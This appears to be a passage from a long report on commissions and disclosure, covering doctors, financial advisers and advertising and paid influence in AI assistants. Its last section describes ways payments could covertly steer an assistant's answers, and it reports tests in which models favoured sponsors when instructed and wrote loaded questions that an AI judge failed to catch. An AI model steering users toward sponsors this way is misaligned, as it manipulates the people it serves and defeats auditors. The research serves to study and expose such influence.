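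Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, probably because the experimenters told clients when an adviser had chosen to say nothing. A patient whose doctor doesn't mention a commission normally gets no such warning. The sums were also tiny, and an adviser who gives up a few dollars to look honest to a stranger may not give up $300 a patient.

In Deck and Tracy's coin-jar experiment, by contrast, concern for clients' ratings restrained advisers only when advisers did not have to disclose the conflict, because disclosure led clients to expect self-serving advice. If clients expect every adviser to exaggerate, an honest adviser has less reputation to protect, and r shrinks.

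The effect of disclosure may also depend on the profession. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, reports that disclosure reduced bias where advisers believed that clients should come first, and increased it where they thought everyone looked after themselves. This favours disclosure in medicine, at least among doctors who take the profession's stated ethics seriously.

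### Doctors with a public record

Researchers can seldom see undisclosed payments. Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019) could study them in *Mandatory Disclosure* because twelve American drug companies had released their payments for every state, ten of them because of legal action. The data covered $316 million paid to 316,622 doctors between 2009 and 2011, when only Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont made such payments public.

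In those three states, 11% of doctors took money, compared with 42% in states without a disclosure law. But the doctors who took money there received more, an average of $2,436 a year compared with $1,340 in states without a law. This fits a cost like r. A doctor who would pay $30 to avoid embarrassment would refuse a $20 lunch but accept a $2,000 consulting contract, and the company may have to offer more to keep him.

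Some places, including West Virginia and Maine, made companies report to state officials, who kept the data confidential. Doctors there took payments almost as often as doctors in states with no such law (37%). Public and confidential reporting required similar paperwork, so the paperwork probably did not cause the difference in payments between them.

Minnesota disclosed only payments of $100 or more. Chen and colleagues found 18 payments of $99 there and 3 of $100, compared with 2,806 of $99 and 2,260 of $100 in states without disclosure laws. The Minnesota numbers are small, but it is hard to see why a doctor would prefer $99 except to avoid disclosure.

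The comparison between states has a serious weakness, because Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont also restricted gifts to doctors. Those restrictions, rather than disclosure, may explain some of the difference in lunches. A change within Massachusetts gives cleaner evidence. The state's law took effect in 2009, but officials put the data online only in November 2010. Payments per doctor then fell by 36% relative to other states. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the other states, as if that state had published the data instead. Between 5% and 10% of these tests showed a fall as large, so chance remains a possible explanation.

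A change in payments matters to patients only if it changes their treatment. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) examined prescriptions by 5,730 doctors at teaching hospitals in Massachusetts and four other states, for two years before the Massachusetts law and two years after. In an appendix, Chao and Larkin estimate that the law reduced brand-name prescriptions by Massachusetts doctors by 20%. The doctors did not write significantly more generic prescriptions, so the total fell by about 6%.

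Prescribing changed before anyone could look up a doctor's payments. Chao and Larkin conclude that some doctors wanted to avoid appearing biased, and that patients and hospital managers did not cause the change. The gift restrictions are again another possible explanation, since they also applied before the data went online.

It is also unclear which doctors responded. In the published paper, the effect came mainly from doctors who had prescribed the most brand-name drugs. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, whose figures come from a smaller set of doctors and drugs, reports that those who accepted the most money did not change significantly. The two accounts seem to be in tension, though the doctors who prescribed the most brand-name drugs may not be the ones who accepted the most money.

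Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used insurance claims to study the same law. According to INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing*, they found that prescriptions of brand-name statins fell by 46% to 54% compared with neighbouring states, and brand-name antidepressants by 50% to 56%. Generic prescriptions also fell, but by less. They suggest that doctors became more careful about overdiagnosis in general. That may be true, but generic manufacturers rarely pay doctors, so something other than the law could also have reduced prescriptions in Massachusetts. It is therefore more believable that the law reduced brand-name prescriptions than that it reduced them by this much.

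The national register seems to have had less effect. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021), Guo, Sriram and Manchanda followed $100 million in payments from the makers of 16 diabetes drugs to 50,000 doctors over 29 months. Publication had no significant effect on the average monthly payment. Payments may even have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. But doctors and companies knew in advance that the data would be published, so some may have changed their behaviour earlier.

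Companies can also use a register to see what their rivals pay. In the clinic example, clinic A could look up the $300 and decide to offer $350. In Medical Xpress' *Are disclosure laws the cure* (2019), Manchanda says companies seemed to move money from less loyal doctors to more loyal ones.

The total payments reported in Open Payments roughly doubled, from about $6.5 billion for 2014 to more than $12 billion for 2023. The rise doesn't prove the register failed, because it now covers more kinds of clinician and nobody knows what companies would have paid in secret. But publicity has not stopped the payments. Research on prescribing is a little more encouraging. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* mentions earlier studies that linked the national law to fewer brand-name prescriptions, though only for certain drug classes and regions.

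### Insurance agents who changed the product

Advisers can also keep the commission and avoid the disclosure by recommending something else. In India this happened almost overnight.

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, trained people to pose as customers and visit life insurance agents. The agents sold three main products: term insurance, which is cheap and pays out only if the customer dies within a set period; whole life insurance, which adds a savings plan; and unit-linked policies, which invest those savings in shares. Anagol and colleagues calculate that term insurance combined with a savings account can be worth over six times as much to the customer as whole life insurance.

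Agents earned far more on whole life insurance than on term insurance. Term insurance was plainly the right choice for customers who asked for affordable protection for their families, but only 5% of agents recommended it alone, and 74% recommended only whole life insurance. One agent told a customer that term insurance was for government employees, and another asked whether he was planning to kill himself.

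From 1 July 2010, agents had to disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, but not on whole life insurance. Before then, they had recommended unit-linked policies in 80% to 90% of visits by customers who asked about them. Afterwards, they did so in 40% to 65% of such visits. After adjusting for the type of insurer and meeting place, the fall was 19 percentage points. Recommendations of whole life insurance rose by about 17 points, while recommendations of term insurance did not increase.

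The visits before and after the rule were not perfectly matched, because more of the later ones were to agents of the state-owned insurer. But the drop was sudden, and it also appeared when only that insurer's agents were counted. Agents already had to disclose a policy's total charges, so the new rule revealed only how much of that money went to them, which they evidently wanted to hide.

The same thing could happen with the clinics. Suppose clinic C is worth $250 less to the patient than clinic A and pays a $300 commission that the doctor need not disclose. He must disclose the commission from clinic B, which costs him $30 and cuts p from 0.9 to 0.5. Recommending B now earns him $20 on balance, but recommending C earns him $45, because the patient suspects nothing and p stays at 0.9. Her expected loss rises from $180, when he recommended B before the rule, to $225. A disclosure rule that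 covers only some commissions can leave her worse off than no rule.

Competition helped Indian customers slightly. Some needed term insurance but believed that whole life insurance was right for them. If they said they had heard this from another agent rather than a friend, the agent advising them was about 10 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance. But agents mostly recommended term insurance in addition to whole life insurance, rather than instead of it.

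### Keeping drug salespeople away

A ban doesn't depend on anyone's shame or scepticism, but it must be enforced. Many American teaching hospitals have limited what drug companies' sales representatives may do on their premises. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 of these hospitals with similar doctors elsewhere. The market share of the drugs that representatives promoted fell by 1.67 percentage points from an average of 19.3%, a relative fall of about 9%, while the share of drugs that nobody promoted rose.

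Eleven of the hospitals restricted gifts and the representatives' access to the building, and had a way to enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those eleven, but at only one of the eight hospitals that lacked at least one of these measures. Hospitals chose their own policies, so the strict ones may have differed in other ways, but partial restrictions seem to have achieved very little.

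Chao and Larkin's appendix compares these limits with the Massachusetts disclosure law in the same data. The law is associated with 0.129 fewer prescriptions per doctor each month for each brand-name drug. The hospital limits are associated with only 0.035 fewer, a figure that falls just short of the usual standard for significance. The comparison gives reason not to assume that anything called a ban is stronger than a disclosure law, but it can't settle which works better, because the Massachusetts law also included restrictions and the hospital average includes weak policies.

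### When a commission does some good

Economists' more basic objection to bans is that commissions can lead advisers to take sellers' costs into account. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the seller with lower costs makes more profit on each sale, so it can outbid its rival for the adviser's recommendation.

Suppose clinic B can do the operation for $100 less than clinic A, and going to the wrong clinic costs the patient $200. If A is 75% likely to be the better match, choosing A over B saves the patient $100 on average, which equals the extra cost of the operation. If everyone's dollars count equally, the adviser should recommend A only when it is more than 75% likely to be the better match.

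Without a commission, an adviser with an alpha of 2 recommends A above 50%. He ignores clinic B's lower cost because it doesn't affect him, and it doesn't affect the patient either if both clinics charge the same price. A $200 commission moves his cutoff to exactly 75%, while a $300 commission moves it too far, to 87.5%.

If every probability is equally likely, a ban in this example wastes an average of $12.50 per patient, while the excessive $300 commission wastes about $3. But if the two clinics have the same costs, the ban wastes nothing and the $300 commission wastes about $28. A ban is most attractive when sellers' costs differ little, or when the seller that pays the most merely has the highest mark-up.

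In this model, disclosure makes sellers offer smaller commissions, which can go wrong in the same way. Disclosure helps if the commission falls from $300 to $200, but not if it falls to $50. The risk is greater with conscientious advisers, because a commission influences them less. An adviser with an alpha of 4 would need a $400 commission to take full account of clinic B's lower cost.

This argument is sound for total costs, but patients may reasonably not care about a saving that clinic B keeps. If clinic B lowered its price by $100, an unpaid adviser who wanted the best deal for the patient would take the saving into account without a commission. The argument is stronger where an insurer pays and the patient never sees the price. Even then, the insurer could reward the patient for choosing the cheaper clinic.

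The model also assumes that clients know commissions exist and expect some bias. Anagol and colleagues describe a later version by Inderst and Ottaviani in which naive clients ignore the commissions and get less suitable recommendations. The Indian customers who accepted whole life insurance presumably resembled these naive clients. In an earlier model, commissions pay advisers for finding out what suits each customer. If a ban removes the commission, somebody else has to pay for that work.

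### Britain and the Netherlands ban commissions

Britain and the Netherlands both tried disclosure first in finance. British life insurance salespeople had to state their commission in pounds from 1995, and Dutch advisers had to disclose theirs on complex products from 2009. Both governments later decided that disclosure was not enough.

Since 31 December 2012, Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commissions from the companies whose investment funds or pensions they recommend. Instead, the adviser and client agree on a fee, which the client can pay directly or out of the investment. The Dutch ban took effect a day later and also covers mortgages and life insurance, on which British brokers still earn commissions.

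In 2014, the consultancy Europe Economics reviewed the British ban for the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. It found that advisers were recommending fewer of the products that had paid high commissions and more of those that had paid little or nothing, as we would expect if commissions had been steering the advice. The regulator raised the qualifications it required of advisers at the same time as the ban, so better training may explain part of the improvement, but training alone would not obviously move sales away from the products that had paid the most.

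Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, according to the same review. Before the ban, a typical actively managed fund charged 1.5% a year, of which about 0.5% went to the adviser and 0.25% to the online platform that held the investment. Versions without commission commonly charged 0.75%. An investor with £50,000 in the fund would pay £375 a year instead of £750.

The client did not save the whole £375, because she now had to pay the adviser and the platform separately. Europe Economics thought that advice might have become more expensive for some people. The clearer gain from a ban on commissions is that it removes the sponsor's influence, since an adviser who charges 0.5% for any fund has no reason to prefer one fund over another. He still has a reason to recommend investing over paying off a mortgage, because a percentage fee depends on the client having investments.

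Bans, like disclosure rules, can leave gaps. In August 2009 India's mutual fund regulator banned the entry charges that had mainly paid for brokers' commissions, but insurance agents could still earn commissions on unit-linked policies, which are similar investments.

### People who lost their adviser

The main complaint about the British ban is that some people can no longer get advice. Many savers had thought advice was free, and some decided not to pay once they saw the fee. Advisers also lost interest in small accounts. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the Treasury and the regulator published in 2016, reported that about two thirds of retail investment products were sold without advice in 2014–15, up from about 40% in 2011–12. The share of advice firms that wanted new clients to have at least £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015.

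Commissions let advisers serve small savers, who did not notice what they were paying. Someone with £10,000 in a fund paid about £50 a year through its charges. An adviser can't do much work for £50, but wealthier clients paid the same percentage on far larger sums, which partly covered the cost of advising small savers. If a small saver now has to pay several hundred pounds for a recommendation, it may be sensible to refuse.

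Defenders of the ban reply that the old advice was never free and was often not worth having. The Indian customers would have been better off with no advice than with an agent who steered them into whole life insurance. But British advisers differed from Indian insurance agents, and a saver who leaves everything in a bank account for thirty years may lose more than a commission would have cost her. The growth in sales without advice doesn't measure how many people the ban harmed, because some of those buyers had lost an adviser, while others had discovered that they could choose a cheap fund online themselves.

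In 2014, Europe Economics found little sign that advice was significantly harder to get, and most advisers told it they could take on more clients. This fits the later figures if the clients they wanted were rich. The objection therefore seems correct for people with small savings. It is a better reason to give them cheap or publicly funded advice than to restore commissions, which would bring back steering for everybody.

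The objection is weaker in medicine. A patient or her insurer already pays for the consultation, so a doctor who loses clinic B's $300 still has a reason to see her. A free AI assistant is closer to the old financial adviser, because somebody has to pay for its answers. That money could come from subscriptions or separate ads instead of commissions, though.

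## What payments do AI companies take today, and what do they tell users?

OpenAI funds ChatGPT partly through subscriptions and partly through ads shown separately from the chatbot's answers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the ads in January 2026, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Testing began in the United States on 9 February. Adults on the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription, could see the ads, while people on more expensive plans could not. Free users could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day.

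In its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI told users that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It also promised to label every ad and keep it visually separate from the answer. If OpenAI keeps that promise, a clinic that advertises in ChatGPT is paying only for ad space, not for a recommendation. OpenAI has repeated the promise several times since, but this is still the company's own account of what it does.

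OpenAI expanded the ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the spring, and to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* also reports an expansion to 31 European markets. At the end of August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that it was selling ads in more than 40 countries and earning revenue from them at a rate of $1 billion a year. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users, so that was roughly $1 a year per user. A single $300 referral commission would bring in as much as a year of ads for 300 users, which gives any company in OpenAI's position a strong financial reason to consider commissions.

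### How OpenAI chooses and prices an ad

An advertiser on ChatGPT describes the conversations in which its product might be relevant and sets a maximum bid. A custom language model interprets the user's conversation and runs an auction among the eligible ads, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. The guide gives no formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by a relevance score and charge the winner just enough to beat the runner-up.

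Suppose clinic B bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.4, while clinic A bids $3 and scores 0.6. Multiplying bid by relevance gives B 2.0 and A 1.8, so B wins even though A suits the conversation better. B pays $4.50 a click, the price at which its total would equal A's 1.8.

In February, OpenAI gave users a simpler account, saying that if several advertisers were competing, it would first show the one most relevant to their chat. A user who relies on that will think an advertised clinic was the best match for her question, when it may have been the second-best match and appeared first because it had a bigger budget.

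At first, advertisers could pay only for views. In May, OpenAI introduced payment by the click in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), and it now recommends a maximum bid of $3 to $5. The one account whose costs are known paid $1.72 a click, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. Rijo estimates that the click was worth about $0.26, if advertisers expect the same return they get from Google. One account is weak evidence, but if ChatGPT ads do return so little, advertisers will want lower prices or more persuasive ads.

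OpenAI has been testing new ad formats in ChatGPT. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes one that puts several advertisers in a single placement. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports another that shows ads while ChatGPT is still working on its answer.

The largest change came on 16 September, when OpenAI announced Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can now chat about the product with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI is testing this with some American advertisers. Choi (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat.

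A sponsored agent is like a clinic's sales representative with a desk down the corridor from the doctor. Patients expect the representative to favour the clinic, and nobody needs to hide the payment. But users who have just had honest advice in the same app, in much the same style, may not adjust when the adviser changes. The experiments with coin jars and lotteries give little reason to expect that a label will be enough to prevent this.

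Advertisers can also choose whom to reach. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) summarises tests by the news site 404 Media, which bought ads. An advertiser can upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers, and OpenAI matches them to ChatGPT users. Targeting the people on a list requires at least 25,000 matches, but advertisers can use a shorter list to exclude people. OpenAI said that advertisers cannot see which people it matched.

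### Health ads since February

OpenAI told users in February that ads in its test could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It added that it would expand as its safeguards matured, so it never promised to keep ads away from health topics permanently.

The rule lasted about two months. In April OpenAI stopped blocking ads near medical, legal and financial advice by default, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. By August OpenAI had updated the February announcement three times to list new countries, but had not changed the sentence about health topics. A user who checked the announcement that month would have wrongly concluded that a clinic could not advertise beside her health question.

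OpenAI's current *Ad policies* (2026), dated 20 November, allow the company to approve American advertisers case by case in several areas of health care, including hospitals, urgent care centres, dentists, medical tests and health insurance. OpenAI still refuses ads for invasive or high-risk procedures and experimental treatments, and generally doesn't allow medical ads outside the United States.

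OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend, but a passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily exclude a conversation. A dentist's ad could presumably appear when someone asks what a crown costs, but no ad should appear when she asks about her mother's cancer. Many questions are harder to classify, such as where to get a scan this week, which people usually ask because of a health concern. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the question of how a language model could reliably identify sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

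Ads are now common near health questions. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, entered 50,006 commercial questions into ChatGPT in July. Ads appeared with 28.69% of the questions it classed as health care, compared with 25.94% overall. Search Engine Journal points out that these were shopping questions, not personal health conversations, so the figure isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its own rules.

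The November policy also covers advertisers who make their money from referrals. Before a company that connects users with other providers collects any personal information, it must prominently disclose that role and explain that another business will provide the service. But OpenAI does not require it to say that the provider pays for the referral. A health insurance broker could satisfy the rule by telling customers that an insurer will supply the plan, without mentioning that one insurer pays the broker more than the others do. The Medicare brokers' customers needed to know about the payments, since they already knew that the plans came from insurers.

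### Who sees the ads

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, discusses who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and cheaper plans. It is based on *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a paper the three wrote with Ro Encarnación. The researchers created 91 accounts that imitated users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and ethnic make-up, and held more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, mostly for consumer goods and similar products.

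That is fewer than three ads per hundred conversations, far below SE Ranking's figure, which came from questions about things to buy.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. The odds of getting one fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If that rate held throughout, an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have had about 64% lower odds. The researchers could not establish why. Advertisers might have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated users might have talked about different things. The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

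People who can afford a more expensive plan don't see ads, so the burden of advertising already falls on those who pay little or nothing. Go subscribers pay and still see ads. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, mid-priced plans like Go are lower quality than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions.

### Other companies' assistants

Qiu and Mei compared what the companies had published about their assistants by May 2026. The table combines their findings with less official reports on Gemini, Perplexity and Grok.

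| Assistant | Paid items | What the company has said |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer | The whole conversation can trigger an ad |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below or, in some countries, within the AI summary | Google draws them from its ordinary ad campaigns |
| Google Gemini app | None as of March 2026 | Google had not ruled ads out |
| Meta AI | No documented paid placement in chats | Meta may use AI chats to choose ads on its other services |
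| Perplexity | Withdrew from advertising | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Grok | No documented ad product | Elon Musk has proposed paid suggestions |
| Claude | None | Anthropic promises no ads and no influence from advertisers |

Microsoft and Google place ads closer to the answer than OpenAI does. Microsoft's Copilot introduces an ad with a short passage, which the company calls an "ad voice", explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. Even if the answer above is unaffected, the assistant is giving the user a reason to look at the sponsor's product. Google began showing ads with its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). An ad inside a summary is harder to tell apart from the summary than an ad below it.

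Search Engine Land reported in March that the Gemini app carried no sponsored items. The evidence on Perplexity and Grok is weaker. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a page on a personal website, reports that Perplexity "walked away entirely" from ads. Chris Ungureanu's marketing blog reports that Musk proposed charging for a place among Grok's suggestions in August 2025. Such a payment would come much closer to a referral commission than anything OpenAI says it sells, but Qiu and Mei found no official document showing that xAI, Grok's developer, had introduced it.

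Anthropic's pledge covers sponsored links beside a conversation, product placements that the user did not ask for, and influence on the answers. Like OpenAI's, it is an assurance, though an outsider can check part of it by looking for ads. Anthropic has also used the pledge to win customers. It advertised during the Super Bowl, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* cites a finding that the public liked its commercials better than OpenAI's. A company that has publicly staked its reputation on taking no ads would lose more by taking them secretly, so the pledge raises r in the earlier formula, provided that somebody would find out.

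### Fees for ads and commissions on sales

OpenAI has also charged commissions. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from some merchants within ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* names Etsy, Shopify and Walmart among the participants. OpenAI said at launch that merchants would pay a small fee on each completed purchase, and that the fee would not affect users' prices or the products ChatGPT showed them.

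This fee was a referral commission, and OpenAI disclosed it, though in an announcement and without stating the amount. OpenAI also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each had Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI presented this as a convenience for users, and it may well have been, but it also meant that a merchant who had agreed to pay the fee could rank above one who hadn't.

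In March 2026 OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout and let merchants use their own checkouts instead. Qiu and Mei still listed Instant Checkout among the company's commerce projects in May. The advertising guide describes fees for views and clicks but doesn't mention a percentage of each sale, so it is unclear what happened to the original fee.

Ad fees and commissions are becoming harder to tell apart. Suppose clinic B pays $4 a click and one visitor in 50 books an operation. The clinic spends $200 on ads for each new patient, not far from the $300 commission. OpenAI earns its $4 whether or not the visitor books, so it has less reason than a commissioned adviser to care which clinic she chooses. It still has some reason, because a user is less likely to click on B's ad if ChatGPT has just persuaded her to go to clinic A.

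Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* reports that OpenAI has promised to let advertisers also bid for each action a customer takes. If the action is a booking, clinic B would be paying OpenAI for a patient, much as it pays the doctor. Only the separation between the ad and the answer would distinguish this payment from a referral commission. Most campaigns now use either click bidding or bidding that aims for outcomes such as sales, though an advertiser can aim for sales and still pay by the click.

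### Assistants that drug companies fund or clinics own

Some assistants are built for doctors, such as OpenEvidence, an American service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. It is free to doctors and has earned most of its money by selling advertising to drug and device companies. Doctors see the ads while deciding what to prescribe, but their patients do not see them and have no reason to know they exist.

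Larkin and colleagues found that doctors at teaching hospitals prescribed fewer of the promoted drugs when their hospitals restricted sales representatives. This gives some reason to doubt that doctors will resist ads, even though they can recognise them and know more about drugs than patients do. An ad beside the answer to a clinical question could be more effective than a representative's visit, because it appears while the doctor is deciding, or less effective, because nobody is there to persuade the doctor. Public registers would not help much here, because Open Payments lists payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, while the advertiser pays a software company.

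At least one company that gave doctors free software has taken secret payments. In 2020 Practice Fusion, an American supplier of electronic medical records, admitted that an opioid maker had paid it to design an alert prompting doctors to consider opioids. The alert looked to doctors like a neutral clinical reminder. The case shows that such an arrangement is practical and that doctors may not detect it despite their training, though it is not evidence against OpenEvidence.

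Amazon's position resembles self-referral. It owns One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics, and an online pharmacy. In January 2026 it introduced a health assistant for One Medical's patients, which can answer questions using their medical records, book appointments and help renew prescriptions. Amazon earns money when a patient visits its clinics or fills a prescription at its pharmacy, so it can profit from the assistant's recommendations without payment from an outside clinic.

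Amazon's ownership of One Medical is hardly a secret, and a One Medical patient who asks its assistant for an appointment probably wants one there. The harder case is a patient who may not need an appointment. Amazon gains from every visit, so it has a commercial reason to have its assistant suggest one when a few days' rest would be enough. Researchers could test for this by giving the same symptoms to Amazon's assistant and an independent one, and comparing how often each advised a visit. Amazon's benefit depends on the number of patients its assistant sends to One Medical. The AMA's rules would not let a doctor refer patients to a business she partly owns on those terms.

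Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, raises a similar problem outside medicine. Amazon sells ads in Rufus, sells its own products, and charges other merchants what it calls a referral fee, a percentage of each sale they make on its site.

### Has anyone found secret payments?

No published evidence shows that the operator of a major assistant has taken undisclosed payment for the content of its answers. Qiu and Mei found no company that openly auctioned places in the text of an answer, and the ads in the ChatGPT audit were clearly separate from the responses. In laboratory tests, most models favoured a sponsor when nudged, so an operator could steer users this way, but the tests are not evidence that any operator has done so.

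This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the audit checked where the ads were, and an operator could tilt its answers without moving the ads. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), a marketing site's account of paid placements, offers more direct evidence, reporting that 88% of advertisers were not cited in the answer they had paid to appear beside. We would expect a lower figure if buying an ad also bought a mention. But the 12% citation rate could still be suspicious if similar companies that did not advertise were cited only 5% of the time. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether advertising affected the answers.

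Researchers have also found undisclosed commercial links in the outside tools that assistants use. Many assistants connect to these tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. For example, an assistant might ask a travel tool for hotels and base its recommendation on the list it gets back. For *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers in November and found evidence of ads in only 579, or 0.57%.

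Disclosure was poor where ads appeared. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 ads for five things: a sponsored label, the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship, and separation from unpaid results. Only 9.3% had an explicit label, and 42.2% had none of the five. Nearly two thirds of the links hid their destination.

Most of the ads that researchers could trace to a tool's owner were unlabelled affiliate links, which typically earn the owner a commission if the user buys something. When the researchers changed a general question into one about buying, many tools returned different ads, but disclosure did not increase.

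The study did not confirm that anyone had been paid, or test how often assistants passed the links on to users. It also missed tools that require a password, so it probably undercounts the ads. Still, these links are the closest parallel found so far to the secret commissions in Buffalo. Suppose a tool that lists clinics puts clinic B first because B pays the tool's owner $300 a patient. An assistant that relies on the list may recommend B, even though the assistant's operator was paid nothing and doesn't know about the deal. Even if OpenAI fully keeps its promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, the promise covers only the ads that OpenAI sells, not deals like this one.

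## How can payment change an assistant's answer, and do models go along?

A sponsor can pay to change an assistant's answer without adding an ad to it. The operator can instruct the model to favour a sponsor, rank the sponsor's pages higher in the assistant's searches, train the model on answers that lead to sales, or auction influence over the wording. A sponsor can also pay the owner of an outside tool, as with the tool that lists clinic B first. When researchers gave models released up to late 2025 a mild instruction to favour sponsors, most followed it. There is less evidence on newer models, and it is more mixed.

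| Where the money enters | What the user sees | Is there an item to label? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's standing instructions | An ordinary recommendation | Yes, if the answer names the sponsor; no, if the payment only affects emphasis, omissions or questions |
| Search and ranking of sources | An answer with its usual links | The paid source, but not the sources it displaced |
| Training | An ordinary answer | Only if a particular sponsor's product appears |
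| Outside tools | A result from another company's service | Yes, if the tool marks it and the model passes the mark on |
| Auction over the text | A fluent paragraph | Only the paragraph as a whole |

### Instructions and loaded questions

The model reads an operator's standing instructions before the user's message, and users don't normally see them. An operator can add a sentence about sponsors in a minute, at no cost, and put a label beside clinic B's name whenever the assistant recommends it.

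Paid influence is harder to label when it affects the conversation before the recommendation. Suppose clinic B pays for referrals. Clinic A has better surgeons, clinic B has a shorter waiting list, and both are equally easy to reach. The assistant asks the patient whether she cares more about a short wait or an easy journey, but doesn't ask about the quality of the surgeons, which matters most to her. She truthfully says a short wait, and the assistant recommends clinic B.

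Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether an assistant's choice of questions could steer simulated shoppers toward a sponsored product. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions, and a separate recommender saw each shopper's answer but didn't know which of two products had a sponsor. Across 40 cases, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after questions designed to leave out the rival's main strength. The loaded questions left 12 shoppers worse off and none better off. An AI judge checked 20 of these conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. An auditor who only compared the recommendation with the user's stated wishes could therefore miss the steering.

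GPT-6 Sol wrote the loaded questions because Li explicitly told it to. When Li told it only that the platform benefited from one of the products and that it should remain helpful, the model asked fair questions in 39 of the 40 cases, and no choice changed.

### Sources, training and tools

Many assistants search for pages and write their answers from what they find. Qiu and Mei describe how an operator could add a sponsor's bid to the score that decides which pages the model reads. Suppose an assistant recommends clinic B in 70% of its answers when B's page is among the sources, and in 10% when it isn't. If a payment raises the page's chance of selection from 30% to 90%, the share of answers recommending clinic B rises from 28% to 64%. The model treats its sources the same way with or without the payment, so testing the model alone would reveal nothing wrong.

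A sponsor might also pay for a higher position. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent, which chooses products for the user, picked the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. That share rose to about 65% when the products differed little in other ways. The preference is modest, but it could be worth a lot to a company that bought the top position in millions of conversations.

Some agents also keep notes about the user from one conversation to the next. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) added a preference for a named news publisher to these notes, which raised the publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. For GPT-6 Astra with a right-leaning publisher, that chance rose from 24% to 78%. No sponsor was involved, and an agent should respect a preference that the user really holds. But an operator could probably get a similar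 effect by writing such a note for a sponsor, and the user would see only a list of sources.

Training can build the influence into the model itself. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 58,999 sample answers with ads written into them, scored on relevance and coherence for the user and on ad effectiveness and likelihood of a click for the advertiser. Models trained on high-scoring examples improved on both sets of measures. One technique in the collection is to identify the emotion behind a question and present the product as relief, so a clinic's ad written this way would use a patient's fear to sell her an operation.

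The models in that study receive a particular ad with each question, so the operator has a product to label. An operator could instead reward a model during training whenever users booked with a sponsor. The model might then favour the sponsor in every conversation without being told to, leaving the operator with no particular product to label. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that training could create or reduce an agent's preference for items from a particular source. Outsiders would struggle to measure how a sponsor's deal affected such a model, because they would need a version trained without the deal for comparison.

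When an agent uses an outside tool, the user sees a sponsorship label only if the tool's owner includes it and the model repeats it. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that the label reaches the model as ordinary text, which the model can repeat or omit. They propose that tools send the label in a separate field, which the user's app could display regardless of what the model writes.

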